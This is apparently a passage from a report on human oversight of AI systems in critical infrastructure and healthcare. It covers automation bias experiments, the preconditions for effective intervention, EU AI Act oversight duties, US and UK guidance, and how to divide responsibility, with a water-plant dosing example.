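| Monitor | The radiologist compares the output with the image and the patient's history | Senior radiologists and safety staff look for clusters of overrides and changes in alert rates | Compliance officers and regulators read audits and reports of harm |
| Assess risk | She considers what the mistake could do to this patient | They work out whether the mistake is recurring, and why | They compare the hospital's use of the software with its approved use |
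| Decide | She relies mainly on her own judgement | A committee follows an agreed process | They follow legal procedures |
| Intervene | She overrules the output, asks for a second opinion or alerts another team | The hospital has the model retrained, limits it to certain patients or suspends it | They order corrections, or restrict or withdraw approval |

The layers depend on each other for information. If the radiologist overrules the software without recording it, she helps one patient, but the safety staff have one less case to help them find a pattern. Finding a pattern is also of little use if nobody has agreed how to respond. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but there was little standardisation of which results should trigger action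 or what that action should be. A safety officer might therefore see the software's error rate double without knowing whether she is supposed to switch it off.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI, including air traffic control and hiring. In the hiring exercise, they noticed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template seems useful for finding such gaps on paper, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it prevent more errors. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which might need built-in limits before deployment.

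### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer has to pick out the signal (evidence that an output is wrong) from background noise. Querying a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and querying a correct output is a false alarm.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70 percent of the wrong outputs and mistakenly queries 2 percent of the correct ones.

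| | Reviewer queries it | Reviewer accepts it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output is wrong | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Output is correct | About 200 false alarms | About 9,790 correct acceptances | 9,990 |
| Total | About 207 | About 9,793 | 10,000 |

Only about 1 in 30 of the outputs she queries contains an error, so the colleagues who handle her queries may start to dismiss them. Her overall accuracy is also misleading. She judges about 98 percent of outputs correctly, but a reviewer who accepted everything would be right 99.9 percent of the time without catching any errors.

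The theory separates her ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence she wants before raising a query. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.6.

Now suppose her manager tells her to catch 90 percent of errors but gives her no better information. Her sensitivity stays the same, so she can only comply by raising queries on weaker evidence. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of almost 10 percent. She would catch 9 errors instead of 7 but raise roughly 770 more false alarms. Clearer displays or better training might raise her sensitivity, which would let her catch more errors without so many extra queries.

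False alarms can also do harm. If the reviewer wrongly "corrects" 10 of the 200 good outputs that she queries, she adds more errors than the 7 she removes. An organisation therefore needs to know how often its overseers spoil good outputs, as well as how many bad ones they catch.

### From noticing an error to stopping it

A query protects nobody until someone acts on it. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention:

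- **The information is available.** If a technical fault prevents a scan from reaching the AI server, the radiologist sees no warning, and she might take this for a clear result.
- **The overseer detects it.** *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules. Researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule into the last scan, and about 83 percent of the radiologists missed it.
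- **She interprets it correctly.** A radiologist may notice a shadow but dismiss it because the software gives a very low probability of bleeding.
- **She is able to act.** She needs authority, skill, willingness and an accurate understanding of the situation. If several people share the job, they also need to coordinate.
- **The intervention is feasible.** There has to be an action that would reduce the risk in time and at an acceptable cost.

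In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a useful way that control rooms calculate the time available. The "last time to decide" is the deadline minus the time an action takes to have its effect. If an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes, and switching power to another route takes 15 minutes, the operator has 5 minutes to decide. If she recognises the problem in the sixth minute, she can no longer reroute the power in time.

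Because every precondition has to hold, moderately good performance at each step can still produce poor oversight. These probabilities are invented too, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Probability of success | Probability of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is available | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The overseer detects it | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| She interprets it correctly | 0.90 | 0.68 |
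| She is able to act | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| The intervention is feasible and works | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The overseer recognises about 7 errors in 10 but stops only about 5. Even if the overseer recognised every error, only 65 percent would be stopped. Spending the whole budget on a better display may therefore help less than a company expects if its operators still need a manager's permission to stop the system.

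The multiplication is valid only if the company measures each step under the conditions that the earlier steps create. A shutdown timed in a quiet training room will probably be faster than one by an operator who has just discovered a fault during a busy shift. A heavy workload could weaken detection, interpretation and coordination at once.

### Experiments on complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults, sometimes missing one. Volunteers caught far fewer of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught nearly all of them when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Complacency therefore seems to depend on a person's other tasks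 as well as on their attitude to the machine.

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem that the automation did not detect, and a commission error when they follow its bad advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this distinction from a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues.

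The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. The radiologists were shown suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

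| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists gave more wrong ratings than right ones when the suggestion was wrong. The drop is probably larger than the harm caused by bad advice, because good advice may have raised the figures in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

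Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested doctors who had completed a course on using such models. A copy of its registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists an enrolment of 44 and says participants had to hold a Pakistani medical registration. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on health-care innovation, each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases, and their average accuracy was 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the bad advice affected only the three cases that contained it, accuracy in those cases would have been about 23 points lower. Patel gives the overall gap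 as 14 points rather than the raw 11.6, possibly because the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found smaller losses in accuracy. Participants interpreted images, then saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong.

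With those figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. A hospital could therefore buy such a system and see its results improve while its radiologists still often failed to correct the system's mistakes. A hospital that relies on its radiologists as a safeguard has to measure both average accuracy and how often they catch the AI's errors.

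Older simulator experiments in air traffic control showed a similar pattern. An aid that detected conflicts between aircraft improved experienced controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload while it worked reliably. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis to test whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do best where people were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because those people were also better at judging when to overrule it.

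The AI systems in that analysis are now several years old, and newer ones outperform people at more tasks. This probably makes it harder for an overseer to improve on the average output. She might still be worth having to catch rare but disastrous errors, which barely affect average accuracy, but only if she can recognise them.

### When an overseer notices an error and does not act

These experiments mostly measure whether people recognise bad advice, which participants could reject simply by giving a different answer. In real work, an overseer may have to stop trains, delay a treatment or wake up an engineer. She could recognise an error and still have good personal reasons to wait, because everyone can see the disruption if she turns out to be wrong, while some colleagues may doubt that she prevented an accident if she is right.

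People can also intervene too readily. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a 2017 air traffic simulation by Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, in which participants supervised software that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The researchers added explicit links to the display to help participants diagnose faulty advice. When traffic was complex, participants detected and diagnosed faults better with the links. But the links also led them to take control from the software whether or not there was a fault, so counting interventions alone would have made the display look more successful than it was.

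Air traffic controllers have fairly broad powers to intervene. In the case Gaube and colleagues describe, a controller can change or reject an AI recommendation, ask a colleague to verify it, or temporarily switch off a function and work manually. The controller shares oversight with a supervisor who watches several sectors of airspace. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between the two as one way oversight can fail, since each may expect the other to act. Overseers also have legal duties, but these do not help much if each person thinks the duty is someone else's.

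An organisation needs to know whether an operator missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet, because the two failures call for different solutions. An operator who missed the error may need a better display or fewer other tasks. One who kept quiet may need clearer authority, or a manager who won't punish her for an unnecessary stop. Logs can show whether she opened the detailed data, raised a query or tried to override the system, but not what she was thinking, so after a simulated fault a trainer should also ask her what she noticed and when.

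### Do the proposed remedies work?

A common first idea is to warn overseers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study, tested this on a simple task, classifying patterns of dark and light cells. In one experiment, the simulated AI always gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People misclassified 4 percent of those patterns without AI, 35 percent with AI, and 32 percent with AI and a warning. In a second phase, which tested whether people had picked up the AI's bias, the error rate was 24 percent without the warning and 15 percent with it. The warning seems to have done more to limit how much of the AI's bias people absorbed than to stop them from following its wrong advice.

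Clinicians may react similarly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

Longer training could in principle help more, because it can teach overseers where a particular system tends to fail. But in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues conclude that the benefits of training overseers and of showing them confidence scores seem inconsistent. In the trial of trained doctors, every doctor had taken a course, which clearly did not make them immune to automation bias. Patel takes the trial as proof that automation bias isn't an education problem, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

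Explanations have a similar record. The display in the air traffic simulation helped people find faults but also encouraged needless takeovers. The radiography participants lost accuracy when the AI was wrong, even with a heatmap. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. An explanation is probably most useful when the overseer can check it against something else. A grid operator who learns that a plan depends on a particular line can check whether that line is in service, whereas a highlighted patch on a scan mostly shows a radiologist where to look.

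A confidence score could help an overseer decide which outputs to check closely. If 8 of the 10 wrong outputs in the earlier example were among the 500 with the lowest confidence, the reviewer could examine those 500 closely instead of glancing at all 10,000. The other 2 errors would then be more dangerous than before, because they would have higher confidence scores and nobody would be checking them. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, which found young pathologists the most vulnerable to automation bias, recommends using confidence measures but notes that their effect on training would need a dedicated long-term study. Confidence scores are reasonable to try, as long as the organisation first checks that outputs with low confidence are wrong more often.

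The overseer can also record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Participants in the radiography experiment did this, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy far less than it did for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The result is encouraging, but the tasks and measures differ too much to show that recording a judgement first made the difference. It also fits the idea that an overseer should be as independent as possible of the system she checks.

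Making a first judgement does not keep a reviewer independent after she sees the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, such as an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted or greater trust in the AI than in themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so some residents may have become surer of an answer without any new evidence from the image.

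Recording a first judgement also takes time, which an organisation that bought the AI to save time may not want to spend. It could require this step only for high-risk cases and a random sample of the rest. At TenneT, an operator might write down which lines she expects to overload before she opens the evening's plans. This would take a minute or two and might expose a bad forecast.

Organisations can also insert known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. One advantage is a more precise estimate of how often an overseer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 real errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 35 to 93 percent. If she catches 35 of 50 inserted errors, the range narrows to between 55 and 82 percent. The inserted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to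 recognise them. They must also never affect a patient or a power line, so a hospital or grid company would be wise to use recorded cases or a simulator. The experiments above used deliberate errors to measure automation bias, but none tested whether regular exposure to such errors keeps overseers alert over months of work.

### How far laboratory tasks resemble control rooms

Errors are much more common in these experiments than they should be in a system that an organisation trusts with critical work. The AI was wrong in 30 percent of the later mammograms and in half of the doctors' cases. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists with a commercial product in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, but the AI made at least one false finding in half of the 20 examinations. Researchers need frequent errors because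 they can't ask a radiologist to read 10,000 scans. Participants who see errors this often have more chances to become suspicious, so the results may understate how much people rely on a system that is nearly always right.

Experiments are short compared with the work they simulate. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a 2026 study of air traffic control, used a 24-minute simulation with three 8-minute phases, and the automation malfunctioned only in the last. According to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours, and their attention can fail in quiet periods as well as busy ones. The review also lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks. A controller who has used the same tool for a year may behave differently, either because she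 has learned its weaknesses or because her skills have faded. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that measure how an algorithm's effects change as people keep using it.

Study participants may differ from professionals. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 air traffic experiment, tested 204 undergraduates who took part for course credit or a small payment. Students can reveal a general weakness in human attention, but they lack years of experience and don't risk losing a licence. The mammogram results suggest that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, so the students' error rates are a poor guide to those of licensed controllers.

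The largest difference may be in the work. A mammogram experiment has one reader and a correct answer. Mussi and colleagues, who worked with grid, rail and air traffic organisations, describe decisions with many possible actions, conflicting goals, uncertain forecasts and several people who have to coordinate. These decisions often have no single correct answer. A switching plan can be safe but worse than another plan, and the operator only sees the outcome of the plan she chose. This makes even counting hits and misses difficult, because experts may disagree about which recommendations were wrong.

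Colleagues could make real oversight better or worse than these experiments suggest. A simulation with several roles tells us more about this than a test of individuals. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) used one to study partly automated trains, considering drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers together. Research on AI for rail traffic managers is at an earlier stage, and *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant* reports preliminary results from small experiments.

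The evidence is thinnest for electricity. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage, and experiments that count how often professional grid operators catch its mistakes are hard to find. A grid company with a training simulator could collect some of this evidence itself by putting a plausible but wrong plan into a simulated shift, with the usual telephone calls and interruptions. If the operators followed the plan, the trainers could find out whether anyone had doubted it and what had stopped them from saying so.

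## Who is responsible for oversight

A grid operator who doubts a switching plan can reject it only if other people have told her where the software tends to fail, left her time to check the plan and made clear that she may say no. Some of these people are her managers, and others work for companies she has never dealt with. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) extends responsibility for what an AI system does to programmers, data scientists, content providers and many others. This fairly describes how such systems are made, but such a long list is little help during a fault, because everybody on it can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

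### Six parties and what each needs

| Party | Main duties | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer, which builds the model | Test the model and document where it fails | Data from real conditions of use, and reports of errors |
| System vendor, which sells the product containing the model | Design the display and the stop function; pass on warnings; announce updates | The developer's documentation, and knowledge of the customer's work |
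| Operating organisation | Decide where to use the system, assign overseers and keep a fallback | The product's known limits, staff who can judge them, and the power to switch features off |
| Front-line overseer | Check outputs and intervene | Evidence she can use, training, time, and authority to stop the system |
| Senior management | Decide how much risk to accept, pay for staff, and support people who stop the system | Honest reports, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) |
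| Regulator | Set requirements, inspect and order changes | Incident data, technical staff and legal powers |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mainly about much larger risks, sets conditions for effective review that resemble the preconditions Gaube and colleagues list for monitoring and intervention. Without these conditions, a reviewer's approval is largely a formality. The same conditions apply at higher levels of oversight. A regulator that can suspend a system but has no data on its errors has little basis for deciding when to act, much like an operator who can stop a system but cannot see what it is doing.

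Information often gets lost between the parties. A developer may know that its model does badly on a rare kind of scan and tell the vendor in a document that the hospital never receives. Having fewer parties does not necessarily help. Uber developed its driving software, ran the test cars and employed the vehicle operators, so there was no customer who could have refused the product.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

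The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed, binding rules for human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which is usually the vendor.

Article 14 covers design. The provider must make the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. It can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

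- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers before introducing it in their workplace. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3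 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An organisation needs both a technical means of stopping an AI system and staff with the authority to use it. A stop button is useless if the shift rules forbid anyone to press it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, separates the two in its checklist, classifying the ability to pause, override or reverse a decision as a technical measure and clearly defined responsibilities as an organisational one.

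The articles have weaknesses. Neither explicitly requires that overseers have time, although the "support" in Article 26 could include it. Article 14 treats awareness of automation bias as a protection, but in the experiment on warnings, people warned that the AI made mistakes followed its wrong advice almost as often as people who weren't warned. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes, without offering evidence, that oversight works, and that it leaves standards bodies to define what makes oversight meaningful.

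An operating organisation can also become a provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the new provider's position. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the seller of a general office assistant put this in its terms, a utility that adapted the assistant to advise on water treatment would have a much weaker claim to the seller's help.

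### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six in critical infrastructure: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system in these sectors is high-risk only if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in managing and operating the infrastructure.

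The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for efficiency, convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A program that monitors a gas main for dangerous pressure would probably qualify, whereas one that forecasts electricity demand for billing would not. TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify because its developers could call it optimisation, but a bad switching plan might overload a line. Its classification could depend on whether other equipment would disconnect the line safely, and on how a court regards the health risk of a blackout.

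According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) say that human involvement does not keep a system out of the high-risk class, so the operator's approval would probably not change the classification. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also published the draft in May, two months before the definition changed.

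A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document why it believes the system qualifies and register the system, and the authorities can ask for that documentation.

### When the EU rules apply

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The European Union cited late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons.

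| AI system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
| --- | --- |
| Safety component in one of the six infrastructure uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Software that prioritises patients for emergency care | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a train, car or industrial machine | Not directly; the laws for each sector are to include similar requirements |

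For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can also limit Article 14 where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. The Omnibus does not give the Commission this power over Article 26, so a hospital's duty to assign competent overseers should remain even if the manufacturer's design duties change.

Many high-risk systems will be exempt from the Act for years. It will apply to a system already on the market at the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so a copy that a private utility buys in 2029 could be exempt if the product first went on sale in 2027. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

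Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to ensure that their staff know enough about AI to use it. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they now only have to take measures that support this knowledge and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It divides voluntary responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. Cloud providers are to vet their suppliers and watch for suspicious activity. Developers are to test for failures and dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Owners and operators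 are to account for AI in their cybersecurity, be open about how they use it, and share results with developers.

The last of these tasks is useful because a developer can't see how its model performs inside a power station. But the framework treats an operator as a single party, so it does not help a utility decide whether the shift supervisor or the duty manager may switch a system off.

The framework has also lost most of its institutional support. The department developed it with an advisory board that President Biden had ordered it to create. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees at the same time. In December 2025, CISA, which is part of the department, left the framework off the resource list in its guidance on AI in operational technology. A company can still use parts of the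 framework, but it would be a mistake to treat it as current policy.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

CISA wrote that December 2025 guidance with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It has four principles.

The first is to understand AI. Owners and operators should agree responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates their products. They should also train staff to check AI output against another source, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

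The second principle is to consider whether a given use of AI is justified, since an established technology may do the job. In a fictional example, a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets its targets beforehand, including 25 percent less downtime and few false alarms. Under the guidance, a buyer should require the vendor to disclose what AI its equipment contains, and to tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. The contract should also specify when AI features can be switched on or off, and give the operator control over this.

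Under the third principle, governance and assurance, senior leaders commit to the arrangements, and data owners, model developers and users each have defined tasks. The company first tests the system away from live equipment. It also sets thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy, for going back to a non-AI system.

The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes. A company should keep an inventory of its AI components and everything that depends on them. Its logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. The agencies advise particular caution when AI directly influences physical controls, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. The company's emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but leave each company to decide who those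 people are.

All of this is voluntary, but a utility can make parts of it binding on a vendor by writing them into a contract. It has the most bargaining power before it buys. The clauses on warnings and on switching off AI features seem especially worth having, since an overseer may be unable to act without them.

### NIST's planned profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and plans a version for critical infrastructure. According to Sheh and Stanley, this version will help infrastructure operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It will also cover predictable behaviour, safe failure and the old equipment many operators still run.

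This could help with the information that gets lost between parties, but there is little to use yet. The web page for NIST's *Concept Note*, last updated in April 2026, has that short outline and a mailing list sign-up, but no draft of the profile. A US water utility that ignored all three American documents would break no rule about AI, though it would still have to meet legal limits on drinking water quality.

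### England's paired health standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a more developed scheme, with separate safety standards for the manufacturer of a health IT system (DCB0129) and the organisation that deploys it (DCB0160). Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover health IT in general, so they apply to AI products without a separate AI law.

Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. The officer makes sure that the organisation follows its safety process and keeps three main documents: a plan, a hazard log, and a safety case report containing the argument that the system is safe enough to use. Senior management must provide the staff and money for this work.

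Software that looks for bleeding on head scans, for example, may miss a small bleed and leave the scan low in the queue. The manufacturer's officer records this hazard, and her team identifies the causes, rates the severity and likelihood of harm, and decides how to reduce the risk. The manufacturer can improve the software or change the display, but only the hospital can ensure that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within an hour. The manufacturer includes this condition in the safety case it passes to the hospital.

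The hospital's officer then makes her own assessment. She may find that a single radiologist covers three sites at night and can't read unflagged scans within an hour. The manufacturer's argument would then fail at this hospital after 10 pm, even though the software works as described. She can ask for more staff, limit the software to daytime use or advise against using it. Management must authorise the deployment and accept any remaining risk. If the manufacturer later changes the model, it and the hospital must both assess the change.

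This arrangement makes a named clinician on each side responsible for checking whether the other side's assumptions are true, which nobody at Uber was responsible for. But the officer does not watch the software during a shift, so the radiologist still has to catch individual mistakes. An officer with a full clinic and two hours a week for safety work may also approve a file she has barely read. The standards date from a time when most health software behaved the same way until somebody changed it, whereas a model's accuracy can drift without any update.

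The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since strengthened the legal basis for such standards by allowing ministers to apply NHS information standards directly to IT suppliers and enforce them. NHS England is also reviewing the two safety standards.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it addresses | Is it binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
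| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from the same dates |
| Homeland Security framework | Five groups, from cloud providers to the public sector | No |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Infrastructure owners and operators | No |
| NIST infrastructure profile | Infrastructure operators and their suppliers | No, and NIST has yet to publish a draft |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturers and users of health IT in the English NHS | Yes, now |

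### Three lines of defence

Managers in an operating organisation often divide responsibility for risk using the three lines of defence model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The first line is the people who do the work and their managers, who also deal with the work's risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who set rules and challenge the first line. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are working and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

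For an AI system at a water company, plant operators would be in the first line, water-quality and cybersecurity specialists in the second, and auditors in the third. One advantage of this three-line model is that other people also check for the operators' mistakes.

In the three lines of defence model, the lines can weaken each other, as Scott Sagan's work on redundancy would predict. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge people who were making money. A utility could repeat this if its second line approves AI systems from paperwork alone and has nobody who understands how the plant works.

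### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood argue that much confusion about supervising AI comes from using "oversight" and "control" as synonyms. In their terms, control is operational and happens before or during an action to prevent failure, for example through a programmed limit or a person who has to approve each step. Oversight either works through policy and governance or takes place after the event. It finds failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time.

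Human oversight usually includes stepping in, but Manheim and Homewood count that as control. In their sense, an operator who approves each recommendation exercises control, whereas an auditor who reads last month's approvals exercises oversight. A person who monitors an automated system and occasionally interrupts it does some of both, because monitoring can't prevent anything unless it triggers a control.

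An organisation can have plenty of oversight but very little control. A committee, an annual audit and a complaints procedure might all work well without stopping a bad output from reaching a pump. This may be acceptable if the harm is reversible. Manheim and Homewood mention bank fraud, which a bank can sometimes find and reverse after the transaction. A water company can't reverse a harmful dose of chlorine that people have already drunk, so it needs control as well as oversight.

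One proposal is to record, for each method of supervision, which risks it addresses, what the human does, what it depends on, how it can fail and when it will be reviewed. The proposal also includes a five-level maturity scale. At the lowest level, teams have no clear view of their risks and any controls are "safety-washing". At the highest, they document measures for every appropriate risk before any use, even internal, and keep monitoring for new risks. Nobody has yet shown that organisations with higher scores have fewer accidents. The written record is easier to justify, because whoever writes it has to explain why having a person in the loop should be enough.

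### A dosing adviser at a water company

A useful division of responsibility has to be detailed. Suppose, for example, that a water company buys an AI system that reads a treatment plant's sensors and recommends a chlorine dose every 15 minutes. Too little chlorine may leave harmful microbes in the water, and too much can make it unsafe to drink. An operator approves or rejects each recommendation, and a conventional controller blocks any dose outside fixed limits.

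| Task | Who does it | What that person needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the system for use at this plant, and set the dose limits | Head of operations, with the agreement of the water-quality scientist | Test results from this plant and the vendor's list of known failures |
| Approve each change of dose | Shift operator | Current readings, the reason for the change, and time to compare them |
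| Monitor during the shift | Shift operator | A hand-held test kit that does not depend on the software's sensors |
| Monitor over months | Process engineer | Logs of recommendations and overrides, with laboratory results |
| Stop the system | Shift operator, process engineer or security lead, without asking permission | A switch that returns the plant to its earlier dosing rule, and practice in using it |
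| Inform the vendor | Duty manager, during the same shift | A named contact and a contract that requires a reply |
| Restart the system | Process engineer and water-quality scientist together | A known cause, a correction and a successful test on recorded data |

At 2 am, dirt on a chlorine sensor makes it read too high, and the software recommends a lower dose. The operator thinks this is odd because neither the flow nor the temperature has changed. She tests a sample by hand and finds less chlorine than the sensor shows. She rejects the recommendation, switches the software off and calls the duty manager, who informs the vendor. Dosing continues under the old rule. In the morning, the process engineer cleans the sensor and checks the logs for earlier nights when nobody noticed the fault.

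One person can stop the advisory system, but restarting it takes two. Restarting too early may leave a town drinking badly treated water, while stopping for no good reason may make the plant use more chemicals than necessary for a few hours. The vendor can't restart the system, because it isn't responsible for the town's water and may want its product running again. This rule works only because stopping the system leaves the plant in a safe state. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, as it might be on a moving train, the company has to design a safe way to stop before it gives anyone the authority to do so.

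The hand test is essential to this arrangement, so it belongs in the kind of record that Manheim and Homewood recommend. They give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over, and ask what happens when its owner uses it to transport children. The water company would have a similar problem if it ran the plant remotely at night. The operator could still approve every dose, and the organisation chart would look the same, but she could no longer take a sample.

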